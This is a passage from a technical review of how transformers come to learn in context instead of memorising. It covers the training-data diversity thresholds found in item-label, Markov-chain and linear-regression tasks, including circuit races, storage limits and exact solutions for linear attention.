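The predicted exponent matches the 1.41 measured in trained transformers more closely than the precision of the inputs justifies. A memorisation exponent between 0.65 and 0.75 rounds to about 0.7 and gives a prediction between 1.33 and 1.54. But the steep rise in the threshold with *N* is still good evidence for a race. The number of labels a feedforward block can store does not depend on the length of the list, so a pure capacity limit would give the same threshold for every *N*.

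Nguyen and Reddy also tested in-context learning on its own by using new items at every training step, which made memorisation impossible. As predicted, the median time for in-context learning to appear was proportional to *N*. The quadratic growth that Muşat and colleagues derived does not occur here, because each token already pairs an item with its label and only one attention pattern has to form.

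Competition also explains several effects that Chan and colleagues observed. More classes and more varied images slow memorisation. Repeating the query's class within a list gives the in-context circuit a stronger signal. With a Zipfian distribution, the network quickly memorises the common classes, but the rare ones keep c₁ above zero long enough for the in-context circuit to form.

### Why identical settings give different results

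The formation time depends exponentially on β₀, which varies with the random starting weights. A network that starts at β₀ = −0.2 takes about 50 per cent longer to form the circuit than one that starts at 0.2, so its threshold in *K* is about 77 per cent higher.

Near the threshold, some networks should therefore learn in context and others memorise, even with the same data and settings. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks close to the threshold from different random starts. In a set with 9,666 items, in-context learning usually either appeared early or did not appear within about 450,000 iterations, so the set's average accuracy would describe hardly any of the individual networks. The threshold of 10,000 items is better understood as the point where the odds of learning in context change.

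The two labels are rarely exactly balanced within a list, which also helps the circuit to start. If 55 of 100 items have a positive label, the query's label is positive 55 per cent of the time, so copying the average label is slightly better than guessing. This pushes *w* in the right direction before the network can match items.

If every list contains exactly 50 of each label, this push disappears and the bracket in the first equation becomes e^β − 1. Both *w* and β can then drift below zero, away from the in-context solution. Networks trained on balanced lists had a much higher threshold, and many more runs failed. The same thing happened in Reddy's experiment when every list contained every label. Without an easy partial solution, success depended much more on the random start.

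### Losing in-context learning again

In-context learning can fade after it has formed, an effect called transience. Chan and colleagues saw it in some of their runs, while Reddy did not see it in his smaller network. In the theory of Nguyen and Reddy, it results from slow memorisation combined with weight decay. The in-context circuit removes most of the loss, so the feedforward block memorises much more slowly, but it does not stop. Meanwhile, weight decay pulls *w* down. If λ is the strength of weight decay on *w*, then after formation *w* follows:

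we^w = c₃/λ

Here c₃ measures how much the block still has to memorise. It starts at about 1 and falls towards zero. With λ = 0.001, *w* is 5.2 when c₃ is 1, 1.7 when c₃ is 0.01 and 0.6 when c₃ is 0.001, by which point copying has little effect on the output. Without weight decay on *w*, copying would never fade. The researchers could reproduce the fading in their one-layer transformer only by applying stronger weight decay to the attention layer than to the feedforward block.

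The assumption that the two scores add up leads to another testable prediction. When the query's class is missing from the list, a network that relies on copying will copy the label of an unrelated item, which is wrong half the time. Its loss on these queries should be about −½ times the logarithm of its loss on new classes that appear in the list. For example, if its loss on those new classes is 0.01, its loss on queries with a missing class should be about 2.3. In the runs where in-context learning faded, the measured losses followed this relation closely.

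The two circuits may be independent only in this network. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer transformer without feedforward blocks. The network first used in-context learning, then switched to a mixed strategy in which it recalled the query's label but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the list. Both strategies used the same second-layer heads. The change came from first-layer heads that stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position.

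Because the two strategies shared these heads, they helped each other as well as competing. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network stayed on a long plateau. Competition for a learning signal cannot explain the plateau, since removing the competing strategy should have made in-context learning easier. The network learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer from a network that had ended up with the mixed strategy.

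Singh and colleagues also stopped the fading by using the same drawing of a character for the query and its match in the list. Their usual data used two different drawings of the character, which made matching harder. With identical drawings, in-context learning persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading without referring to circuits. They treat the network as a weighted mixture of two ideal predictors, one that memorises the training items and one that generalises. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the data and how complex it is. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but becomes more complex as *K* rises, so the network needs more training before the better fit outweighs the complexity.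 With three fitted parameters, this account closely matched the behaviour of transformers on three tasks, including a version of the one used by Nguyen and Reddy. The account resembles the efficiency account of grokking. But because it depends only on the data and the length of training, it predicts the same result for every random start and does not explain why runs split near the threshold.

### Would a larger network have a different threshold?

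Nguyen and Reddy kept the width of the feedforward block at 512 in all their experiments. They confirmed in a two-layer transformer that formation time grows in proportion to *N*, but they did not repeat the threshold measurement there or vary the size of the network. The exponent of 1.43 and the *K* to the power 0.7 scaling were therefore measured in only one small architecture, and no theory yet explains the scaling.

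Their condition implies that the effect of network size on the threshold depends on whether size speeds up memorisation more than it speeds up formation of the in-context circuit. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, measured memorisation speed on a different task and found that larger transformers needed fewer presentations to memorise a random sequence of 100 bits. If a larger network memorised any given number of items in half the time, but its in-context circuit formed no faster, the threshold would rise by a factor of about 2.7. If the circuit also formed twice as fast, the threshold would stay the same. The clamping experiments suggest that extra heads speed up the circuit's formation, but no one has measured both speeds in the same networks across a range of sizes.

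The speed of memorisation may also change during training. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the training sequences partway through training and found that networks memorised the new set faster than the first. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation. If a network gets better at memorising as it trains, measuring memorisation from the start of training could underestimate the threshold.

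In the same experiments, the networks stored between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter, and total storage grew in proportion to their size. The 512-by-512 matrix in Nguyen and Reddy's feedforward block has about 262,000 weights. At half a bit each, it could hold about 131,000 two-way labels, far more than the 10,000 at the threshold. This rough estimate suggests that capacity does not set the threshold here. Capacity can matter for other tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes a system with both a race and a capacity limit, and networks trained on regression problems have their own diversity threshold.

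## Predicting Markov chains and the two diversity thresholds

In the item-label task, a network that has memorised the labels can ignore the list, but a network predicting Markov chains needs the context whether it memorises or generalises. The Markov chain task has two diversity thresholds. The first comes from a race between circuits, and the second probably comes from a limit on what the network can store.

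A Markov chain is a random sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The chain in this table usually cycles from A to B to C and back to A:

| Current state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A second chain could run backwards, from A to C to B, with the same probability of 0.8 at each step. Over a long sequence, both chains spend a third of the time in each state.

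The task uses *K* Markov chains with random transition probabilities that stay fixed throughout training. Each training sequence comes from one of these chains, and the network has to predict the next state at every position without being given the chain's identity. The sequences are nearly always new, so the network can memorise the chains but not the sequences.

### Four strategies

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, identified four strategies for this task. A network can generalise, estimating the probabilities from the context alone, or memorise, using the context to recognise one of the *K* training chains and then recalling that chain's probabilities. Each approach can use either single-state statistics (how often each state appears) or pair statistics (how often each state follows each other state).

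Suppose a network knows only the forward and backward chains and receives the sequence A B C A B C C A B from the forward one. The true probability that C comes next is 0.8. The four strategies give these estimates:

| Strategy | Reasoning | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | Each state has appeared three times | 0.33 |
| Generalise from pairs | C followed both earlier Bs | 0.60 |
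| Memorise, using single states | The frequencies fit both chains equally well, so average the two | 0.45 |
| Memorise, using pairs | The sequence is about two million times as likely under the forward chain | 0.80 |

The generalising strategies add one to every count, so a state that has not yet followed B still gets some probability. The second estimate is therefore (2 + 1)/(2 + 3), or 0.6. These two chains are a special case. Randomly drawn chains usually differ in their state frequencies, and when they do, single-state statistics are enough to recognise a chain if the sequence is long.

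Memorising needs much less context than generalising. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy, compared ideal versions of the strategies on 128 chains with ten states each. The strategy that memorises using pairs came close to its best performance after about 100 states of context, while the one that generalises from pairs needed about 10,000 to do as well. Memorising can therefore always improve predictions on the training chains, but on a new chain, a network that memorises recalls the wrong probabilities.

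Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 chains and used two tests to distinguish the strategies. In the first, they shuffled the context, which destroys the pair statistics but keeps the frequencies, and so harms only networks that use pairs. In the second, they gave the network a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of fresh ones, as they should be if the network memorises. When they plotted the results by number of chains and training time, each strategy dominated in its own region.

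Measured after 839 training steps, error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains rose, then dropped abruptly at 64 chains. With 128 chains, the network learned to generalise from pairs at around step 600, but its error on new chains later rose. A weighted average of the four strategies reproduced the network's predictions almost exactly. Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only the training chains, and the same weights predicted the later rise in error on new chains.

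### The statistical induction head

The circuit that generalises from pairs is a variant of the induction head. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024), every training sequence came from a new chain with two or three states, so there was nothing to memorise. In the trained transformer, the first layer attended to the previous state, and the second layer attended to every position that followed an earlier occurrence of the current state. Averaging the states at those positions gives the pair statistics, which is why Edelman and colleagues call the circuit a statistical induction head.

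The network first learned to generalise from single states and stayed on a plateau at that level, then its loss dropped abruptly to nearly the best possible value. A one-layer transformer's loss never dropped a second time. In a simplified model, the first gradient step pushes the second layer towards matching states, but the first layer gets no useful information about which position to attend to until the second layer is partly correct.

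The single-state strategy seems to delay the circuit's formation. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains whose state frequencies carried no information, the plateau was much shorter, even when they tested the networks on the original kind of chain. In Reddy's item-label experiments, however, an easy partial solution helped the network form the full circuit, so whether a partial solution helps depends on the task.

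When the next state depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer went through a further stage. They used single states, then pairs, then triples, with a plateau before each abrupt improvement.

### The circuit that recognises a known chain

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits in a two-layer transformer with one attention head and one feedforward block per layer. The Markov chains had ten possible states, and each sequence was up to 256 states long. The researchers replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then kept only the important connections and checked how well the reduced network still worked.

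Memorising from pairs uses an encoder-pool-decoder circuit, which has four steps:

1. The first attention head fetches the previous state.
2. The first feedforward block encodes the previous and current states together as a list of numbers.
3. The second attention head averages these codes over the whole sequence. The result is a task vector, which identifies the chain.
4. The second feedforward block decodes the task vector and the current state into probabilities for the next state.

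In symbols, if λ is the encoder and ψ the decoder, the task vector φ after *n* states and the prediction are:

φ = average of λ(previous state, current state) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

The encoder has to be nonlinear. If it added a code for the previous state to a code for the current one, the average would depend only on how often each state appears. The forward and backward chains would then have the same task vector, even though their pairs are different.

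Both circuits begin with attention to the previous state. In the induction circuit, the second attention head then selects positions that match the current state, while in the memorising circuit it averages over all positions.

To test whether the task vector determines the chosen chain, Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. They also trained linear decoders on the task vectors, and these recovered the chain's identity better than they recovered its pair statistics. The tracing was less clear-cut for networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, where the reduced circuit needed many more connections to work well, but swapping the task vectors still had the expected effect.

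The encoder-pool-decoder design can also generalise. Ten states form 100 pairs, so a task vector with about 100 numbers can hold all the pair statistics. In a simplified network with a vector that large and enough training chains, the circuit did nearly as well on new chains as the ideal strategy, without an induction head. Good performance on new chains therefore does not prove that an induction head has formed.

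### A nearly flat landscape with a slight tilt

The two parts of an induction head are of little use without each other, so what starts their growth? Gibson and colleagues answered this for a simplified attention-only transformer trained on an endless supply of new chains. Because all ten states are statistically alike, they could reduce most of the network's weights to a few numbers. Two of these account for nearly all the growth of the circuit:

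- δ is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state.
- β is how strongly the second layer attends to positions whose record from the first layer contains the current state.

β and δ are both zero on the plateau where the network generalises from single states. A rough calculation suggests that changing them lowers the loss only in proportion to βδ, so neither would have a gradient at the start. The loss would also fall if both became negative, which leads away from the induction head.

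A more careful calculation finds two small additional terms. Near the plateau, for sequences of *N* states:

loss ≈ plateau loss − c_β β − c_δ δ

c_δ ≈ F/(3N)

c_β ≈ I × H_N/(3N)

Here F is about 0.08 for ten states, I is a positive number that depends on the distribution of chains, and H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, which grows like the logarithm of *N*. Both coefficients are positive, so the landscape tilts towards positive β and δ, but only very slightly. For *N* = 1,024, c_δ is about 0.00003.

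The push on δ comes from the chains' slight tendency to return to the same state after two steps. Averaged over random chains with ten states, the probability of this is 10.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The state just before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than a typical earlier one, so attending to it improves the prediction a little. This effect is unrelated to how the finished circuit uses the previous state.

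The push on β comes from the uniform attention of the untrained first layer, which records at each position an average of all the states so far. Suppose B often follows A. The average recorded at a B then tends to contain slightly more A than usual, because an A has often come just before. When the current state is A, attending to positions whose averages contain more A favours B, which is the right prediction. The effect at position *i* is proportional to 1/i, so its sum over the sequence is proportional to H_N.

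At first β and δ grow at steady rates. Once they are close to 1, the softmax in the attention layers makes the loss fall steeply, and the induction head forms abruptly. In the toy model of sparse attention, by contrast, only the weight has a gradient at the start, so attention cannot start learning until the weight has grown.

Gibson and colleagues tested one of the two biases by removing it from the data. After generating each sequence, they redrew its second-to-last state at random, which destroyed the tendency to return but left longer-range patterns intact. The theory predicts that β still grows in proportion to time, while δ grows in proportion to time squared because it now depends on β. Both predictions held in the simplified transformer. The experiment did not remove the bias on β, which is, according to the theory, the main influence on when the circuit forms.

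Since β grows at a rate proportional to log N/N, the time to form the circuit should be proportional to N/log N. Making the sequence four times as long, from 256 to 1,024 states, should multiply the time by 3.2. If the network learns from predictions at every position and not only the last, the time should be proportional to N/(log N)², which gives a factor of about 2.6. In the simplified item-label task of Muşat and colleagues, where a longer list adds only distractors, the same fourfold increase in length gives a factor of 16.

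These timing laws also held in a network with learned embeddings and a feedforward output block, as long as it used plain gradient descent and a separate learned bias for each relative position. With AdamW and predictions at every position, sequence length had almost no effect on the formation time, which the optimiser's adjustment for weak gradients can explain. The laws failed with rotary position encoding, a common method that builds position into the comparison between tokens. Gibson and colleagues measured the two thresholds in a full transformer that uses both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the theory offers a reason why the induction head forms reliably but does not predict when the head forms in that network.

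### The first threshold: a race near 94 chains

Early in training, the full transformer generalises from single states for almost any number of chains. Its later course depends on *K*:

| Number of chains | What happens after the single-state stage |
|---|---|
| Below K₁*, about 94 | The network memorises, first using single states and then gradually pairs |
| Between K₁* and K₂* | An induction head forms, and memorising from pairs later replaces it |
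| Above K₂*, about 7,000 | An induction head forms and should remain |

To locate K₁*, Gibson and colleagues measured the share of second-layer attention on positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current state. They counted an induction head as formed if this share exceeded 45 per cent at any point in the first 10,000 steps. Few networks ended up near the cut-off. Of 64 networks trained from different random starts on 94 chains, some formed the circuit early and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Networks near the threshold in the item-label task split in the same way.

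Above K₁*, the time the induction head takes to form does not depend on the number of chains. But memorisation gets slower as chains are added. This suggests a race like the one in the item-label task.

Gibson and colleagues describe the competition with a gate that makes the network's prediction a weighted average of two circuits' predictions, with weights θ and 1 − θ. Training raises θ when the first circuit gives the correct state a higher probability than the second does. The gradient reaching each circuit is proportional to its weight, so the circuit with the larger weight gets a stronger learning signal. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits develop, a small early lead can determine which circuit wins, even if the losing circuit would eventually have predicted better.

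Increasing *K* may also make the first stage of memorisation less useful, as well as slower to learn. As chains are added, more of them have similar state frequencies, so memorising from single states becomes less accurate even for an ideal predictor. Beyond some number of chains, it does worse than generalising from pairs.

Two interventions provide more direct evidence for a race:

- **Slowing the induction head.** The researchers cut the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. They left the network's calculations unchanged and trained for ten times as long to allow for the slower learning. K₁* roughly doubled.
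- **Speeding up memorisation.** They gave the second feedforward block a learned code for the chain that had generated the sequence, so the network no longer had to work out which chain it was. K₁* rose about tenfold.

Each intervention affected one circuit and had little effect on the other. Cutting the gradient delayed the induction head but did not slow memorisation. Supplying the chain's identity sped up memorisation when there were few chains but did not change how the induction head formed when there were many.

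The first intervention is the cleaner test of causation because it changes neither the training data nor what the network can compute. If storage alone set the threshold, it should not have moved. The second intervention changes the problem as well as the speed, because it gives the network information it would otherwise have to infer. Its larger effect is still what a race would produce. The size of the shifts is harder to interpret, because a tenfold cut in the gradient for one component need not make the whole circuit form ten times more slowly. The doubling of K₁* therefore does not give a scaling law like the one for the item-label threshold.

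A race can also occur between circuits that do not memorise. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a three-layer attention-only transformer on a task that only in-context circuits can solve. The network is wide enough to hold any of three induction circuits, and its starting weights influence which one wins.

### The second threshold: storage near 7,000 chains

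When data diversity is between the two thresholds, the induction head forms first, but memorisation continues because recognising a known chain gives a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from when the induction head formed until the training loss fell below the lowest loss achievable by generalising from pairs. A network can only get below that level by memorising.

This time grew rapidly with the number of chains. Apart from an additional linear term, the fitted curve is:

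memorisation time ∝ 1/(K₂* − K)²

The best fit gives a K₂* of about 7,000. On the fitted curve, memorisation takes 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000, and it never happens with 7,000 or more.

A fit of this kind can't show by itself that the limit exists. Wurgaft and colleagues, whose account weighs how well each strategy fits the data against how complex it is, also predict that the switch from generalising to memorising takes disproportionately longer as task diversity rises. A switching time that grows steeply but stays finite could look much the same over a limited range of diversities. A longer run can't easily settle the question either, because the loss keeps falling slowly and a network that still generalises might memorise later.

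A second estimate comes from counting memorised chains. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 lower than the loss from generalising from pairs. Random differences were typically about this size in networks trained on new chains throughout, which could not have memorised any. Networks trained on a fixed set of more than about 256 chains memorised only some of them, and the share fell as the number of chains rose. Extending this trend in a straight line gives a share of zero at about 5,000 chains. Both estimates are extrapolations, but they are reasonably close for such different methods.

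Gibson and colleagues suggest that the share reaches zero because of a bottleneck in representing and decoding the task vector. Every chain needs a vector that the decoder can distinguish from all the others and turn into the right probabilities, so adding chains can make all of them harder to retrieve. If the model instead had a fixed number of places to store chains, it would still hold some of them, however many there were.

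To find out which part of the circuit sets the limit, they built a reduced model that receives pairs of states directly and averages their codes, so it needs neither attention head. It keeps only the encoder, the task vector and the decoder. This model cannot form an induction head, so its limit is the number of chains at which it stops doing better than the ideal strategy of generalising from pairs.

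They varied three aspects of its size:

- **Task-vector dimension.** The limit grew roughly exponentially with the number of entries in the task vector, up to about 100 entries.
- **Decoder depth.** Going from one hidden layer to two raised the limit from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000.
- **Encoder depth.** Going from one hidden layer to two made almost no difference.

Encoding a pair therefore seems easy, but turning a task vector into the right probabilities is hard. In the full transformer, the task vector can't be larger than the running record that the layers read from and add to, so a wider model should be able to store more chains.

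The reduced model's figures do not carry over to the full transformer, whose second feedforward block has only one hidden layer. With a one-hidden-layer decoder, the reduced model's limit is about 100 chains, far below the 7,000 estimated for the full transformer. This may be because the full transformer's decoder also receives information from the first feedforward block, while the reduced model's decoder receives the current state directly. The reduced model is better evidence about which components matter than about the value of K₂* in a transformer of a given size.

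### Which threshold does model size move?

More storage raises K₂*. The effect of size on K₁*, as on the item-label threshold, depends on whether size speeds up memorisation more than it speeds up the in-context circuit. A result from Park and colleagues suggests that it does. When they widened their model from 64 to 256, it generalised from pairs only with about 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as before. A wider model can still represent an induction head, so they conclude that faster memorisation raised the threshold. They did not measure the two speeds separately, but their explanation fits the later experiment in which supplying the chain's identity raised K₁*.

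The result also shows that whether a training set is diverse enough depends on the model. 500 chains is well above the first threshold for the narrower model but below it for the wider one. The complexity of each chain matters too. With only two states per chain, memorising was so easy that even 2,048 chains were not enough for the induction head to dominate.

The length of training affects which threshold an experiment detects. Suppose a researcher trains the transformer of Gibson and colleagues on various numbers of chains and looks for the smallest number at which it can predict new ones. Soon after the induction head forms, that number is about 94. It rises with further training because networks trained on somewhat more chains switch to memorising, and with very long training it should approach 7,000. Two experimenters using the same network and test could therefore report different thresholds,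 one set by a race and the other by storage.

Comparisons between model sizes also depend on how training is equalised. When Park and colleagues trained every model for 10,000 steps, larger models appeared better at generalising to new chains, which suggested a minimum size for the ability. When they gave every model the same amount of computation instead, that minimum disappeared and smaller models generalised more readily. Small models use less computation per step, so equal computation allows them many more steps. At 10,000 steps, they had apparently not trained for long enough to form the circuit.

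## Linear regression in context and the number of training tasks

In linear regression, as with Markov chains, a network can either recognise a rule from training or work out a new one from the context. Regression has the advantage that the best possible predictions have exact formulas, both with and without knowledge of the training rules. A simplified attention layer trained on regression can also be solved exactly.

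### The task and two reference predictors

Each sequence consists of pairs of an input *x* and an output *y*. The input is a list of *d* random numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w_d x_d + noise

The coefficients *w* stay the same throughout a sequence, and each set of coefficients is one task. The network has to infer the coefficients from the earlier pairs to predict the next output. Before training, the experimenter draws a pool of *K* tasks at random, and every training sequence uses one of them. As in the Markov chain task, the sequences themselves are always new.

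Raventós, Paul, Chen and Ganguli, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared trained networks with two ideal predictors. The pool predictor has the complete list of training tasks. It averages their coefficients, giving each task a weight that depends on how well it fits the pairs so far:

weight of a task ∝ exp(−(sum of its squared errors)/(2σ²))

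Here σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor can do better on average on the training tasks. Ridge regression makes no use of the pool and assumes only that each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With a single input number, its estimate of the coefficient is:

estimate = (sum of xy)/(sum of x² + σ²)

The σ² in the denominator pulls the estimate towards zero when there is little evidence. This estimate gives the best predictions for new tasks drawn from the normal distribution.

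Suppose the pool contains only the slopes 1 and −1, σ² is 0.25, every input happens to be 1, and the noise happens to be zero. The two predictors then give these estimates of the slope:

| True slope | Pairs seen | Pool predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the pool) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in the pool) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 (new) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

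The pool predictor is right almost immediately for the familiar slope, but more evidence makes its predictions worse for the new one, because it assigns more and more probability to a slope of 1, the closest value in the pool.

### Where the networks switch

Raventós and colleagues' main network had eight layers and a width of 128. The inputs had eight dimensions, and each sequence contained up to 16 pairs. With pools of up to about 64 tasks (2⁶), the network matched the pool predictor's error and did poorly on new tasks. As the pool grew, the network moved towards ridge regression at much smaller pool sizes than the pool predictor did. It therefore beat the pool predictor on new tasks but had a higher loss on the training tasks.

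This change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by giving the network more sequences from the same pool of tasks. The extra data moved its predictions away from ridge regression when the pool had between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, and closer to it when the pool had 2¹⁵ or more. The threshold therefore lies between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, and it was the same whether the extra data came from larger batches or more steps. Because more data has opposite effects below and above the threshold, they expect the gradual change to become a sharp transition as the number of sequences per task approaches infinity.

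To check whether a network above the threshold would memorise if given more time, they trained a smaller network, with four layers and a width of 64, for up to 2 million steps. With few tasks, its predictions first approached ridge regression, then moved away as it memorised. Above about 2^11.5 (2,900) tasks, its predictions kept approaching ridge regression, much like those of a network that received a new task with every sequence. Extending training from 500,000 to 2 million steps did not change this threshold.

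The timing of the turn back towards memorisation is further evidence. For pools of up to 1,024 tasks, the step at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as *K* to the power 0.47. By that rule, a network trained on 4,096 tasks should turn back after about twice as many steps as one trained on 1,024. However, the networks trained on the larger pools had not turned back by the end of training.

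Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the conclusion that longer training only brings such networks closer to ridge regression. They point out that a network can approach both predictors at once. Their networks did so in runs with 256 and 512 tasks, and approached the pool predictor faster. They think it likely that all their networks would eventually turn back towards the pool predictor. But those runs used far fewer than the 2,900 tasks at which the equally wide network of Raventós and colleagues changed its behaviour, and their outputs had an eighth as much noise variance. The two sets of runs do not show whether memorisation above the threshold is impossible or only very slow.

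### What moves the threshold

Increasing weight decay over a thousandfold range steadily lowered the threshold, though the networks also performed worse. Increasing the number of input dimensions raised it. Raventós and colleagues tested this in a larger network, lengthening the sequences in proportion to the dimension and keeping the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension in each case. This increase is modest compared with that in the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely, which grows exponentially with dimension.

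Adding width or layers to the small network raised the threshold, but adding width to the main network made no difference. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity affects the threshold only up to a point. If storage alone set the regression threshold, it should keep rising with width. As in the small regression network, the threshold that Park and colleagues measured for Markov chains rose with width over the range they tested.

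### An exact solution for linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculate the transition in a model that omits the softmax and the feedforward blocks. Apart from one minor term, its prediction for a new input is:

prediction = x_new · Γ · (average of d·y·x over the context)

The inputs in this model have variance 1/d, so the average in brackets is a noisy estimate of the task's coefficients. The *d*-by-*d* matrix Γ is essentially all that the model learns.

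The model cannot store individual tasks, but it can still specialise in the training pool. If the number of tasks *K* is less than *d*, their coefficient vectors all lie in a *K*-dimensional subspace of the *d*-dimensional space, and Γ can discard everything outside it as noise. This improves predictions on the training tasks but removes part of any new task's coefficient vector. For a random new task, the removed part averages 1 − *K*/*d* of the vector's squared length.

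The exact solution contains the same expression. The gap is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With noiseless outputs, in the limit of long contexts and many training sequences:

gap = 1 − K/d when K < d, and 0 when K > d

A gap of 1 is as large as the variance of the outputs. With 100 dimensions, the gap is 0.5 for 50 tasks, 0.1 for 90, and zero above 100. Noise multiplies the gap below the threshold by a constant but leaves the threshold at K = d. In shorter contexts, the corner of the curve is rounded, and for large pools the gap shrinks in proportion to d/K. The pool predictor needs a number of tasks exponential in d to do comparably well on new tasks.

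In eight dimensions, this puts the transition at 8 tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of more than 16,000. Both thresholds grow in proportion to dimension, but they measure different things. The linear model generalises once its tasks span the space, while a full transformer with enough data can go on to recognise individual tasks.

Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with softmax attention and feedforward blocks, and the gap for these networks approached zero at slightly fewer than *d* tasks. A likely reason for the contrast with Raventós and colleagues is that Lu's networks trained on far less data, between 4,000 and 64,000 distinct sequences depending on *d*, compared with 128 million for the main network of Raventós and colleagues. The feedforward blocks in Lu's networks were also barely wider than the input, which left little room for storing tasks.

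The calculation assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions and that training reaches the best solution for a fixed set of sequences. Language models mostly train on new text, so Lu and colleagues do not expect all their results to carry over. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, though simulations agree closely with the formulas. The theory describes the finished model but not how it develops during training.

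### How the linear model learns

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the training process for a closely related model of finite size. They merge two of the attention layer's matrices into one and fix a third, which makes the loss a quadratic function of the remaining weights. Training then breaks up into independent directions in the space of weights. Without noise in the training process, each direction follows:

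distance from final value = starting distance × e^(−ht)

Here *h* is the curvature of the loss in that direction, including any weight decay, and *t* is training time. Progress is fastest at the start and then slows, so there is no plateau followed by a sudden drop.

Even so, the outcome depends on how diverse the data is. With ten dimensions and 100 pairs per sequence, training on 10 sequences brought the training loss close to zero while the test loss rose. With 100 sequences, the test loss fell throughout training. Fixing one of the matrices removes the kind of feedback found in the toy model of sparse attention, but the network still memorises when it has too few tasks, so a data threshold can exist without self-reinforcing growth.

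Every sequence in Bai and Huang's model has its own task, so the number of sequences equals the number of tasks. This is why they use d² as their reference point, while the transition of Lu and colleagues comes at *d* tasks. Bai and Huang's model has about d² weights, and with fewer sequences than that, the loss is completely flat in some directions. Lu and colleagues reuse each task in many sequences, so the requirements for tasks and sequences are separate. Their model needs more than *d* tasks to close the gap, and its error also spikes when the number of sequences equals d². Bai and Huang do not call their change a phase transition in the physicists' sense, because they do not study what happens as the system grows.

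### Which tasks, as well as how many

A larger pool does not help with every kind of new task. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact solution to training tasks that vary more in some directions than in others, and to test tasks with a different pattern of variation. In one example with 120 dimensions, the error fell as *K* rose when the test tasks had the same pattern as the training tasks, but it could rise with *K* when the test tasks varied only in directions where the training tasks hardly did. A plausible explanation is that a larger pool lets the model learn more accurately which directions it can discount.

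Letey and colleagues derive a measure of this mismatch, which also predicted the performance of nonlinear transformers. A simpler, related measure applies when the training and test tasks have the same main directions. It divides the variance of the test tasks in each direction by the variance of the training tasks in that direction, then averages the ratios. A direction with a test variance of 1 has a ratio of 0.25 if the training variance was 4, and a ratio of 4 if the training variance was 0.25. Letey and colleagues also find that training on the same distribution as the test tasks is not always best.

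Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, treat the spread of the tasks as a second kind of diversity. They fix the length of each coefficient vector at 1, so tasks differ only in direction. The training tasks come from a cap around one central direction. They measure the cap's angle from its centre to its edge, so a cap of 90 degrees covers half of all directions and a cap of 180 degrees covers all of them.

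With ten dimensions and 50 pairs per sequence, a ten-layer transformer trained on tasks from a cap narrower than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, it did equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the centre. With noisy outputs, the threshold was about 135 degrees. An ideal predictor for the training tasks would fail on the far side, because it could at best choose the nearest task inside the cap. As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the network generalises because it departs from the best strategy for its training data.

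The threshold stayed near 120 degrees when Goddard and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, starting from three, and when they used 2, 3 or 10 layers. A cap of 120 degrees contains a larger share of all directions as the number of dimensions grows, from 75 per cent in three dimensions to about 94 per cent in ten. In ten dimensions, the network therefore generalises to the whole space only after training on most of it. The threshold does depend on the problem. It was about 135 degrees for a classification task, and either 60 or 135 degrees for a nonlinear regression task, depending on how the researchers drew the parameters.

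To see how spread and number interact, they trained 480 networks on pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes. The results fall into three regions:

- **Too few tasks:** the network memorised the pool and failed on new tasks even inside the cap.
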